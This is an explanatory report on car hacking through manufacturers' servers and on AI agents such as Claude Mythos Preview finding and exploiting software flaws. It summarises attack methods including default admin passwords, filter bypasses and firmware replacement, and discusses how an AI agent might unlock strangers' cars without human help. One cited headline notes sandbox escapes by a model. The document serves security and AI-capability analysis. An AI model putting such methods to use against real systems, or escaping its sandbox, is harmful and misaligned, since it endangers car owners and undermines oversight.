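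The Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive Returns to Tokyo with Expanded Chargers and More* (2025) announced the targets for the 2026 contest on 16 October 2025, and the contest began on 21 January. Contestants therefore had about three months to buy the same models, take them apart, find flaws and practise.

A draw the day before the contest decides the order of the attempts. On stage, each team has limited time and a limited number of tries to break into the organisers' device. Going early helps because only the first success in a category earns the full cash prize, and teams earn less for a flaw that someone else has already shown. The organisers report the flaws privately to the makers, who then have 90 days to fix them before the Zero Day Initiative makes them public, according to Security Affairs' *Participants in the Pwn2Own Automotive 2025 earned $886,250* (2025).

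In *Pwn2Own Tokyo 2026*, Bieri (2026) recalls his team's first attempt, in 2025, when Compass Security attacked an Alpine infotainment system and failed. The exploit had worked in the team's tests, but the network address at the contest was longer, which made the payload one byte too long. The team didn't realise this on stage.

Compass targeted Alpine again in 2026 and found that the company had not fixed any of the flaws of this kind from earlier contests. The previous year's exploit still got the team into the new model's firmware very quickly. The team did its research around Christmas, on only two targets, and this time won $10,000 for hacking the Alpine.

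### What the contestants broke into

Contestants at Pwn2Own Automotive showed 49 zero-days in 2024 and won $1,323,750. They showed another 49 in 2025, for $886,250, and 76 in 2026, for $1,047,000. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative reported these totals in *Pwn2Own Automotive 2024* (2024), *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025* (2025) and *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (2026).

The jump in 2026 came with a record 73 entries. VicOne's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025* (2025) reports 50 attempts the year before. More people took part in 2026, but both contests produced about one new flaw per attempt.

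The 2026 contest had six categories. The last column of this table is a count of the 72 attempts that Childs described in his daily results.

| Category | Targets | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Infotainment systems | Units from Alpine, Kenwood and Sony | 35 |
| Level 2 chargers | Slower chargers, including models for the home | 31 |
| Level 3 chargers | A fast charger from Alpitronic | 4 |
| Tesla | A bench unit equivalent to the electronics of a Model 3 or Y | 1 |
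| Operating systems | Automotive Grade Linux and others | 1 |
| Open Charge Alliance | A program that tests how chargers communicate | 0 |

Eight of the 72 attempts failed. Fuzzware.io, the team that won the contest, ran out of time against an Emporia charger, and a team from Autocrypt ran out of tries against an Autel one. Contestants made 16 attempts on the Alpine unit that Compass attacked, and 14 succeeded, although several used flaws that other contestants had already shown.

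Almost all of these wins were on equipment that was not in a car. The infotainment systems were models that owners can fit to an older vehicle, and successful teams typically gained full control of the unit's software. Such units can connect to a car's CAN bus, but contestants didn't have to send anything to a brake or a steering wheel. Chargers are even further from the driving controls. One team got a fast charger to run a playable version of the video game *Doom*. The organisers paid extra to teams that manipulated the signals in the charging cable, which connects the charger to the car.

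Childs lists only one Tesla entry for the first day in 2026. The French company Synacktiv used two flaws to break into the infotainment system through its USB port, and won $35,000. The other 35 of that day's 37 zero-days were in chargers and in other companies' infotainment systems, though some reports attributed all 37 to Tesla.

Synacktiv came closer to the driving controls in March 2024, at a separate Pwn2Own contest in Vancouver. It used a single flaw to take over a Tesla ECU and gain control of the vehicle's CAN bus network, according to Cyber Security News (2024), and won $200,000 and a Model 3. The large prize suggests that the organisers expected such entries to be rare. Synacktiv would still have had to do more work to make a moving car brake or steer.

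The contest is good evidence about finding flaws and building exploits, but weaker evidence about the rest of an attack, because contestants can buy their target in a shop, know which model they will face, and have it set up in front of them by the organisers. An attacker using the Alpine flaws against strangers would still have to find cars with that unit and get within reach of them.

### AI in the contest entries

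In his daily results from Tokyo, Childs doesn't mention contestants using AI to prepare their entries. AI use could help explain the record number of entries, but so could the new categories the organisers had added and some teams reusing work from earlier years.

A Pwn2Own contest in Berlin four months later provides better evidence, though it covered ordinary software rather than cars. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) gives the account of an employee who heard some of the teams explain their exploits. All of those teams had used a language model at some point in their work. Nearly all had used one for the required written description of each exploit, and teams who didn't speak English found it useful for translation. Many had also used a coding agent to look for flaws, and everyone reported that a large share of its findings were false.

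Trend Micro's broader account of the contest is slightly more cautious and mentions a few teams that worked entirely without AI. In Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026), Childs said that submissions to the Zero Day Initiative had risen 450% in a year. He attributed the extra contest entries to researchers who used AI both to find flaws and to write the paperwork. For the first time in the contest's 19 years, the organisers had to turn away people with working exploits.

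AI had become a normal tool for these researchers by May 2026, but "using AI" could mean anything from translating a document to finding a zero-day. People entered the contest, dealt with the false findings and demonstrated the exploits.

Car researchers have probably picked up the same tools, but the tools are of little use until the researchers have unpacked a device's firmware. Much of the software in Berlin was available to download, whereas Alpine encrypts its firmware. Compass decrypted it with a script based on earlier work by another security company, NCC Group. Once someone has published a way to unpack a device's firmware, anyone else can go straight to looking for flaws, with or without an AI agent.

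## Controlling cars through their manufacturers' servers

Connected cars carry out commands from their manufacturer's servers, so an attacker only has to get those servers to accept a request as the owner's or an employee's, and doesn't have to unpack any firmware. Shah (2026), in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*, points out that all the hardware in these cars connects back to some service on the internet, although people tend to think of car hacking in terms of hardware. The manufacturer can't hide that service, because owners expect to be able to unlock their cars from anywhere.

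### Why one mistake can reach every car

A manufacturer's servers hold a record of which customer owns which car. When a request arrives, the servers should check who sent it and whether that person may control the car. A mistake in this check can affect every account, because the same software handles them all. Miller and Valasek would have had to search a slow mobile network for vulnerable Jeeps, whereas a manufacturer's servers can already contact each car.

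The attacker can usually do only what the owner's app can do. In most cases that means controlling the locks, lights, horn and ignition and seeing the car's location, but not steering or braking. Starting the engine this way doesn't normally let a thief drive off, since most cars won't go into gear unless the key is present.

Some servers can do more than the app. Employees may have tools with wider powers, and manufacturers also use their servers to send software updates to cars.

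### Sixteen brands in a few months

In the autumn of 2022, the security researcher Sam Curry and some friends tried out the app for the electric scooters while visiting the University of Maryland. Curry recalls in *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* that all the scooters' horns and headlights came on and stayed on for 15 minutes. The friends realised that nearly every car built in the previous five years had similar remote functions.

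Over the next few months, Shah and six others looked for flaws in the car industry's online services. They found flaws at 16 car brands and at three companies that provided vehicle services. The table shows the main results.

| Company | What the group could do |
|---|---|
| Kia, Honda, Acura, Nissan, Infiniti | Locate, unlock and start a car, knowing only its identification number |
| Hyundai, Genesis | The same, knowing only the owner's email address |
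| Ford, Porsche | Track cars and send them commands |
| Ferrari | Take over any customer's account |
| BMW, Rolls-Royce, Mercedes-Benz | Use employees' internal applications |
| Spireon | Send commands to about 15.5 million tracking devices, mostly in vehicles |
| Reviver | Track and alter digital licence plates |

With Kia, the group could also watch live pictures from a car's cameras. With Reviver, they could mark a vehicle as stolen, which changed its plate and informed the authorities. With Toyota, Jaguar and Land Rover, they report getting access only to customer data.

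The Spireon flaw gave the group more power than an owner's app would. Fleet operators install Spireon's devices in vehicles, including police cars and ambulances, and the group could stop some of these vehicles from starting. They could also have put altered firmware on the devices, though Curry doesn't report that they did. To prove their access, they invited themselves to manage a random fleet account and found they could track the cars of a US police department.

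So many results in a few months suggest such flaws were common across the industry. But Curry lists only the companies where the group succeeded, so the survey doesn't show how many others kept them out.

### Kia, Subaru and the dealers

Kia's services had further flaws. *Hacking Kia* reports that in June 2024 Curry and his colleagues could take control of a Kia's remote functions in about 30 seconds, starting from its licence plate. That time covers running the finished attack and doesn't include the time spent finding it. The attack worked on any Kia with the necessary hardware, even without an active subscription to Kia's connected services. An attacker could also obtain the owner's name, address and phone number, and secretly add himself to the car as a second user. The flaw was in Kia's system for dealers, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Get Keys to Any Kia With Just A License Plate*.

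The Subaru case in November 2024 gives a better idea of the work involved. According to Curry's *Hacking Subaru*, he had bought his mother a 2023 Impreza on condition that he could borrow it and try to hack it. While visiting her for Thanksgiving, he used her login to test the customer app and found it well secured. He then asked Shah to help find websites for Subaru's employees. They found one, took over an employee's account and got past a second login check. They reported the flaw late on 20 November, the day after Shah joined.

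The employees' website covered nearly every connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. The pair could unlock a car, start or stop its engine and find its current location. The website also recorded a car's location, to within five metres, each time the engine started, and the pair could see the past year of these records. They retrieved about 1,600 locations for the Impreza.

To check that no hidden safeguard would stop them, they asked a friend whether they could hack her car. She sent them her licence plate, and they added themselves to her car as authorised users. A few minutes later, they sent the command to unlock it while she watched from indoors. She received no message about the new users or the unlocking. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day, and Curry says that nobody had used it maliciously before then.

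Eaton Zveare, a researcher at the software company Harness, similarly gained access to a carmaker's online dealer platform. According to SecurityWeek's *Flaws in Major Automaker's Dealership Systems Allowed Car Hacking, Personal Data Theft*, more than 1,000 US dealerships used the platform to order cars and manage customers. New users needed an invitation, but Zveare found a way to register without one and gave himself an administrator account for the whole country.

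Dealers could look up a car by its owner's name. With a friend's help, Zveare transferred the friend's car, made by the same manufacturer, to a new account, then used the ordinary app to track it, unlock it and start the engine. He presented the work in 2025 without naming the carmaker. He believed the attack would have worked on any of its models built since 2012 with a standard telematics unit, but he tested it on his friend's car.

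In the Kia, Subaru and dealership cases, the weak point was a system for employees or dealers, who need to look up cars that aren't theirs. Curry observes that an 18-year-old employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a car in California without setting off any alarm, because such lookups are part of the job. He thinks these systems are very hard to secure while employees have this much access by default.

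### Two carmakers' American servers

By 2026, Curry and Shah had found ways to control cars from ten brands, but never those of two particular carmakers. *Hacking Two Automakers* (Shah and Curry, 2026) describes how they broke into both companies' American login systems early that year. The carmakers asked not to be named. The pair would normally have resisted, but agreed because they thought security staff were busy enough already.

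They began by downloading both companies' Android apps and tracing how each one logged customers in. Both login systems used the same commercial software for managing accounts and passwords. The researchers eventually took control of the servers that ran it. According to The Hacker News' *Default 'admin:admin' Server Password Helps Researchers Hack Two Automakers* (2026), the servers had an administrator's page that still used the software's default password. The software company's security guide told customers to remove or protect that page. The carmakers had put a filter in front of the page, but Shah and Curry found a way around it.

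They could then log in as any customer whose account was on those servers. If the account was linked to a connected car, they could do whatever the owner's app allowed, including locating the car, locking and unlocking its doors, and starting and stopping its engine. On some models, they could also sound the horn or flash the hazard lights. They did not report being able to steer the cars or apply the brakes.

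An owner would have had little chance of noticing. The Hacker News reports that the researchers changed the email address and password on an account while the owner's app stayed logged in. They could also send the car's alerts to their own phone instead of the owner's.

Their tests covered much less than they had access to. They ran the whole attack only with US accounts and cars, in February 2026 according to The Hacker News, and sent commands only to cars they owned or had permission to use. In one test they unlocked a car and started its engine with the owner standing beside it, then stopped the engine and locked the car again. Afterwards they put the real email address back on the account. They didn't test the claim that they could have done this to any customer, but their control of the login servers is strong evidence for it.

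Both carmakers closed the hole about two hours after the report.

### The Australian servers

Shah wrote separately about a different attack, on Australian systems, which he and Curry worked on in July 2026. He had bought a new SUV from the brand in 2023 and wondered since then how secure its connected services were. He started by asking which servers the app contacted when he unlocked the car.

The pair soon found an internal tool for the carmaker's employees on the public internet. They could use it to identify a car's account from its number plate. They could also add features to a car and make themselves a second user on the account, but the tool didn't let them control a car remotely.

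They then spent two weeks studying how the carmaker managed its customers' identities. They found an administrator's login details in a website's code. These were for a test system, but Shah had seen enough carelessness by then to suspect that they would also work on the real one. A filter again blocked them, and they spent days getting past it. *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a badly configured second login check also contributed to the attack, which let the researchers take over accounts and unlock cars. The exposed data included customers' names, phone numbers and scrambled passwords.

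According to The Hacker News, the Australian systems belong to the same brands as the American ones. If so, the carmakers' quick repair in February left another way in through Australia, which was still open in July. Mascellino says Shah doesn't state when he reported the Australian flaws or whether anyone has fixed them. Neither account reports any malicious use or says whether the researchers checked for it.

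Together, the two attacks covered the brands' cars in Australia, the United States and Canada. The Australian attack took two weeks of work on the identity system and some days on the filter, though Shah and Curry had years of practice on carmakers' websites. Miller and Valasek spent at least nine months on the Jeep, but they reached its brakes and steering, whereas Shah and Curry reached the door locks and ignition of far more cars.

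### From a contractor's website to the CAN bus

The security company Kaspersky went further into the car itself in a remote audit of one unnamed manufacturer, described in *Grand theft telematics* (2025). The researchers started with a zero-day in a website belonging to one of the manufacturer's contractors. Some of the contractor's employees had passwords weak enough to guess, and the researchers found details of the manufacturer's telematics systems among the contractor's files. They eventually gained full control of the servers that communicated with the cars.

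These servers could send new firmware to a car's telematics unit. The researchers uploaded an altered version, which gave them access to the CAN bus and, through it, to other systems including the engine and transmission. The attacks on customer accounts did not include this step. A criminal who sends commands through an owner's account can use only the functions the manufacturer put in the app, but one who replaces the telematics unit's firmware can try sending his own messages.

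Kaspersky says that an attacker could force a gear change or turn off the engine while the car was moving, which would mean controlling propulsion, one of the driving controls. But it describes the manipulation of critical functions only as "potential", reports no test on a moving car, and doesn't list the steering or brakes among the systems it reached. The Jeep's ECUs ignored some of the most dangerous messages at speed, so access to the engine's network doesn't prove that such an attack would work on a motorway.

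Kaspersky also says the flaw exposed all of the manufacturer's connected cars. It doesn't report installing the altered firmware across that fleet. An attacker who tried this would have to make one version work on many models, and a faulty version could disable the telematics units and end the attack.

### Flaws moving out of the car

A few researchers' successes could give a misleading picture of where cars are weakest. Software engineers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology, whose study McRae reported on, collected a wider sample of 413 flaws in car-related software from the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue, covering January 2022 to September 2024. They classified each flaw by the kind of software it affected, its severity, and the stage of development when it arose.

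External applications, including phone apps, websites and cloud services, accounted for 36.2% of the flaws, according to Öz. Chips and embedded software accounted for 23.5% and telematics for 14.8%. The flaws most often originated in coding, followed by design. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* that about 45% of the flaws had a high severity rating.

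The researchers also compared their results with earlier research covering 2010 to 2019. One of them, Srijita Basu, said that most flaws a decade ago were in the cars' own systems, and that the share in apps, websites and cloud services has nearly tripled since (quoted in gHale, 2026, *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*). A change in how the researchers sorted the flaws might explain some of this shift, but the share still rose when they applied the earlier study's method to the new records.

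The figures cover only reported flaws, and more people may have started looking for them in apps and websites. The database could also miss many flaws like those Curry and Shah found, because manufacturers can repair their own servers without anyone adding the flaws to a public catalogue. Contest results show a similar pattern to the database, though. In the data Wang and colleagues collected in China, cloud platforms, phone apps and chargers together made up 49.5% of all flaws.

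Few of the flaws in the Swedish study are known to have led to attacks. Öz reports that only 17 car-related flaws from the period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's list of flaws that attackers had used. Basu stresses that attackers can't necessarily exploit a reported flaw remotely or use it to reach the driving controls.

For owners, the more immediate danger may be to their privacy. gHale reports that location data from about 800,000 electric Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Skodas, along with owners' contact details, was openly accessible online for several months. The exposure came to light in December 2024, after a whistleblower tipped off a group of ethical hackers. Anyone who found the data could have seen where and when a particular person drove, without sending any commands to the car.

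Basu was surprised by how basic some of the weaknesses were, and mentioned passwords that nobody had changed since installation. Just over two weeks later, Shah and Curry published their account of a basic weakness.

### How close this is to what AI agents already do

Of all the ways to attack a car, going through the manufacturer's servers is the most similar to work that AI agents already do. Curry, Shah and Zveare mostly read code and sent requests over the internet, and they didn't need to remove chips or get parts from a scrapyard. They took apart phone apps to see which servers they contacted, searched websites for things that developers had left behind, and compared the replies to slightly different requests. Programmers give agents similar tasks when they build and test websites. Servers also usually answer within seconds, so an agent can quickly learn that an attempt has failed and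 try another.

The flaws were often familiar. Curry writes that few of his readers in security would find the techniques he used against Subaru new. A language model has probably learned from many descriptions of similar flaws, perhaps including his. AI agents have also begun to attack other companies over the internet. The day before Mascellino's article, the same magazine reported that an agent had run a two-week attack on a European telecom company.

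But the researchers also had to make harder decisions than trying one familiar trick after another. Subaru's customer app was secure, so an agent that kept testing it would have failed. Curry turned to employee websites because he knew from other carmakers that they often had wider powers. An AI agent might well know this too, now that he has written about it. If not, a person could include the advice in the initial instruction, and the attack would still be autonomous as long as nobody stepped in later.

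The Australian attack is a harder test, because no single piece of advice would have been enough. Shah and Curry had to work out that the employees' tool wasn't the way to control a car, despite its many powers over customers' accounts. They then had to keep what they had learned from it and look for a way to log in as any customer. When they ran into the filter, Shah took the effort put into it as a sign that the system behind it was weak. An agent could just as easily have concluded that the system was well protected and given up. To match the pair, it would have needed to keep making reasonable guesses like this through more than two weeks' worth of human work, though it might have worked faster.

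Trial and error is also risky on a carmaker's servers because the carmaker can see it, whereas the Leaf researchers could make mistakes in private on their test bench. During the American attack, the servers began to reject Shah and Curry's requests to the administrators' pages after repeated attempts, though the two adapted and got in. An agent that sent thousands of guesses might get locked out before it learned anything useful, and could also alert the carmaker.

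People also helped Curry in ways that required no skill. His mother lent him a car and a login, and his friend looked out of the window to see whether her own car had unlocked. An attacker could often do without the friend, because many apps show whether the doors are locked. The car and account are more useful because they let the attacker see what a legitimate command looks like, and someone could lend both to an AI system in a few minutes.

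The researchers also used judgement to limit the harm they did. At BMW they stopped once they could look up sales documents, and in the American tests they made sure an owner was present. They were less careful with Spireon, where they sent themselves an invitation to a stranger's fleet and found it belonged to the police. A criminal could ignore such limits, but a carmaker that asked an AI agent to test its servers would need the agent to follow them, because the servers are connected to cars that customers are using.

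It's hard to say how an average attacker would have done, with or without AI, because Curry or Shah took part in nearly all of these attacks on customer accounts, and Shah co-founded a security company. Still, the cases make it plausible that an AI agent could learn to unlock strangers' cars without a person's help, since all the work takes place online and one successful break-in can give access to a whole brand's cars. To reach the driving controls, an attacker would also have to alter the telematics unit's firmware, as Kaspersky did. That means obtaining a copy of the firmware, learning which messages the car's ECUs accept and probably testing them on a real car.

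## AI that finds and exploits unknown flaws in ordinary software

Miller, Curry and the other car researchers found the flaws and built the exploits themselves. AI agents can now do both for much of the software that runs phones, laptops and internet servers.

News reports about AI hacking often confuse finding a flaw with proving it is real or building an exploit. A model may point to a mistake in the code and be wrong. It can prove the flaw is real with a proof of concept, usually an input that makes the program crash. Attackers often gain little from a crash, so an exploit usually has to go further and make the program run their commands.

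### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to CyberGym

In August 2016 DARPA, the agency that had funded Miller and Valasek, held a hacking tournament in which seven automated systems competed for nearly $4 million in prizes. Mayhem, built by a Pittsburgh team, won, according to DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). The organisers of a hacking contest for human experts then invited Mayhem to compete (DARPA, 2016). The systems in DARPA's tournament worked on programs written for the event, whereas today's AI models find flaws in programs that millions of people use.

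Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, gave ten language models tools such as a web browser and a terminal, and asked them to exploit 15 known flaws in open-source software. Given the public description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 in at least one of five attempts. The other nine models exploited none. An exploit cost about $8.80 on average, compared with the researchers' estimate of $25 for a human expert.

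Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws (7%), although it identified the right flaw in five cases. Most of the flaws were in websites, where a good description probably gives an attacker much of what they need to write an exploit. By April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was finding flaws that nobody had described and writing exploits for some of them.

*AI Pentesting Agents* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for AI that finds and repairs flaws, found 18 real vulnerabilities in 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks.

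*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could trigger 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. For each flaw, the agent received a description and the unrepaired code, and had to write an input that triggered the flaw. The test ran this input on the versions of the program from just before and just after the repair. If only the earlier version crashed, the agent had triggered the right flaw.

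The best models succeeded about 20% of the time. The agents also found 34 zero-days, some of them while trying to trigger a different flaw. In April 2026 Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the new model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). The research group Epoch AI thinks models have nearly reached the highest possible score, which is below 100% partly because some of the descriptions are too vague (*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026).

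A harder successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), covers 920 flaws in 139 projects. The median project has about 613,000 lines of code. The agent has to find the flaw on its own, prove that it is real and then repair it.

### An exploit in three hours

In CyberGym, a crash counts as success. At the start of 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested a harder task, building an exploit. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes how he gave agents a zero-day flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages. One of his own AI agents had found the flaw earlier, and no exploit for it was public.

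Heelan set up six scenarios with different goals and protections. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved all six, and agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved four. Together they wrote more than 40 different exploits. Most scenarios took them less than an hour each.

In the hardest task, the agent had to write specified text to a file. Heelan had removed every function QuickJS normally uses to access files and turned on several modern protections. GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours for about $50. Heelan was running four agents at once, so the total cost was closer to $150. He had not seen the solution written down anywhere, though he suspects professional exploit writers know it.

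QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox. The agents used known gaps in the protections, as human exploit writers usually do, rather than defeating any of them in a fundamentally new way. Heelan published his code and the agents' raw output so that others could repeat the work. heise online's *AI and Security* praised this openness and contrasted it with reports where readers have to take a company's word.

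Heelan expects that the number of skilled hackers a group employs will soon matter less than how much AI use it can pay for. He had already seen this on a small scale, when he could keep solving harder challenges by spending more, until he reached the limit of his budget.

### How Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. It gave the model to selected companies and open-source developers through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before others had similar models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports what Anthropic's researchers found in about a month of testing.

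The researchers put a program's source code and a running copy in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection. They asked the model, in a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might be and ran the program to test the guess. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that there was a flaw, with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce it.

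Many agents worked at once, each starting from a different file so that they wouldn't all find the same flaw. The researchers decided where to begin by having the model rate every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defined constants got a 1, and one that handled data from the internet might get a 5.

Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects these errors while the program runs, so running a proof of concept shows whether it triggers one. The team used this method with Opus 4.6 and reported 112 flaws in Firefox, all of which turned out to be real.

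A final agent then judged whether each flaw was real and important. Human contractors checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's developers. In 198 reviewed reports, the contractors gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time. Anthropic's claim of thousands of serious flaws partly assumes that this rate would hold for reports nobody had reviewed yet.

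### Which flaws became exploits

Mythos Preview found more flaws than it could exploit. The table shows the results that Carlini and colleagues describe in most detail.

| Target | What the model found | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | A 27-year-old flaw | Could crash the computer over a network |
| FFmpeg, software for playing video | A 16-year-old flaw | Could crash the program; an exploit would probably be hard |
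| An unnamed program that keeps cloud customers separate | A memory error | No working exploit |
| FreeBSD, an operating system for servers | A 17-year-old flaw | Full control of the server over the internet |
| Linux, from another computer | Several memory errors | No working exploit |
| Linux, from an ordinary user's account | Flaws it could combine | Full control, in nearly a dozen cases |
| Every major web browser | Flaws it could combine | Working exploits, some of which people helped extend |

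The FreeBSD case is the clearest example of autonomous work. The researchers asked the model only to find a flaw and to write exploits that would help them judge how serious its findings were. After working through hundreds of files over several hours, it produced a finished exploit that would let anyone on the internet take over a vulnerable server without a password. Another company had already shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

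The model found the flaw and built the exploit, while Anthropic's staff chose the program and supplied the code. The model worked on a copy, so it never had to reach a real target. It also benefited because the protections that normally stop this type of attack happened not to cover the part of FreeBSD with the flaw.

Linux was harder to exploit. Several thousand scans found many flaws that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but the model failed to exploit any of them because Linux has several layers of protection. It did better when it started with an ordinary account on the machine and tried to gain full control. One Linux flaw often gives an attacker only one forbidden ability, such as reading protected memory, so the model combined two, three or four flaws in a single attack. The Jeep and Tesla attacks needed the same kind of planning, though their steps involved different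 computers.

The model developed the browser exploits only partly on its own. For several browsers, it found the flaws and combined them into a first exploit without help. The researchers then worked with it to make some of these exploits more powerful. One resulting web page could give an attacker access to the core of a visitor's operating system.

Carlini and colleagues also gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in Linux from 2024 and 2025, and it picked 40 that looked exploitable. It then wrote working exploits for more than half of those without help. GPT-4 had done something similar in 2024, but mostly with simpler flaws in websites.

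### What it cost and what people did

The researchers ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total, and got several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000. One of the more complicated Linux exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

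These figures don't include the work of the small team that chose the software, set up the tests, checked results and handled the reports to developers. The researchers spent several days verifying and writing up two of the Linux exploits, though someone who only wanted to use an exploit could skip the write-up.

Expertise seems to have mattered less than in earlier work. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to find a way to take over a program, and by morning it had built a complete exploit, though colleagues had already built the tools. Still, the result undercuts an explanation Brendan Dolan-Gavitt gave when CyberGym came out. According to NYU's *AI agents are getting better at writing code*, he said that zero-day attacks were rare because very few people had the expertise to find new flaws and build exploits.

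### Why source code, a copy and automatic checks help

Heelan thinks AI can replace skilled labour in a task if the agent can search for solutions without human help and check them quickly and accurately. Exploit writing meets both conditions unusually well. An exploit gives the attacker an ability that the program should not allow, so a simple test can show whether it worked. For example, if QuickJS has no way to open a network connection and one arrives anyway, the exploit has succeeded.

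Source code makes flaws easier to find because it contains the names and comments programmers wrote to explain their work. Miller and Valasek spent several weeks on the Jeep's second chip partly because its firmware had neither. An agent with source code can also rebuild the program with extra checks, such as AddressSanitizer, or make it print what it is doing at each step.

An agent that has a running copy of the target software can fail any number of times, because a crash only delays it by a few seconds and nobody else notices. The Keen Security Lab team had no running copy of the Tesla's browser, which made its exploit harder to build.

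Heelan also separates problems an attacker can solve in private from those he has to solve on the victim's system. An attacker can finish an exploit on his own copy of the software before using it. But to move through a stranger's network, he has to explore it while the owner may be watching, and one wrong action can end the attack. Heelan says we can learn less from his experiment about that kind of work. An attacker would face the same problem on a carmaker's servers.

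Automatic checks are also weaker for the flaws that Shah and Curry exploited. When a website accepts a stranger's request as the owner's, nothing crashes, because the code is running as written. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can find such errors, including ways around a login, by comparing what a program does with what it is meant to do. But they say they can't confirm these findings as reliably as memory errors. An agent with two test accounts could check some of the login and access findings by trying to open one account's data from the other.

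The model could also work without source code by first reconstructing an approximation of it from the finished program. Anthropic reports that the model found flaws this way in closed-source browsers and operating systems and in phone firmware, but the company had published no details because the makers had not yet fixed the flaws.

### Current exploit-writing scores

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure its ability, but two harder tests appeared within weeks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the results below, alongside those of an earlier Anthropic test on Firefox that Carlini and colleagues describe.

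| Test | Task | Protections | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript | On | 21 flaws | None |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in V8, Linux and other programs | Off | 157 flaws | 15 flaws |
| Firefox 147 | Several hundred attempts on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine | Browser's outer protections missing | 181 working exploits | 2 working exploits |

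All three tests gave the model a known flaw, so they measure exploit writing and not discovery. ExploitGym also gave it a proof of concept and two hours for each flaw, and required it to run its own code on the target. The test's creators told Epoch AI that only about 60% to 70% of the 898 flaws allow an attacker to run code at all, even with protections off. On that estimate, Mythos Preview exploited about a quarter of the flaws it could have. Its total rises to 226 if flaws other than the intended one count.

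ExploitBench also tests reliability by running a finished exploit several times with the program's memory arranged differently each time, so an exploit that relies on one lucky arrangement fails. For one flaw, the public exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked nearly every time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, and the developer of an earlier exploit had once discussed the approach Mythos Preview used and dismissed it as too complex. Reliability matters to real attackers because they may get only one try. It would matter even more in a car, where a failed attempt could restart the screen in front of the driver.

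Cheng and colleagues tested AI models on 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that thieves had robbed in 2026. The models had to find the flaw in each contract and use it to steal funds in a simulation. Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed on all 12.

Anthropic has since released several stronger models. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 in its June system card as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at tasks such as exploit writing. In its September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the model equals or beats Mythos 5 across its internal tests. Mythos 5.1 also did much better than Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

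Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2, released in November, is even better at finding flaws than earlier versions (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). It also offers the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with stricter safeguards on cybersecurity and biology (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). What customers can get the model to do therefore depends partly on which version they use.

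Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, including results from OpenAI's and Google's own reports, to compare companies. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at an earlier version of Mythos Preview or at tests on which both scored near the maximum.

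Google's Gemini 3 Pro, an older model, scored zero on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can complete a whole attack. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. All three companies have released newer models since Epoch AI's comparison in June, so that comparison doesn't show how their best models rank now.

### How much to trust the findings

Many AI reports of flaws are false, as contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin complained. Forescout, a security company, tested eight models in 2026 on OpenNDS, software for the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. It ran each model five times and asked only for flaws that would let an attacker take over the device. Every model gave at least one false report, and four gave only false ones. Opus 4.6 did best, finding real flaws in three of its five runs. One was a zero-day that Forescout's own researchers had missed when they studied the software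 by hand.

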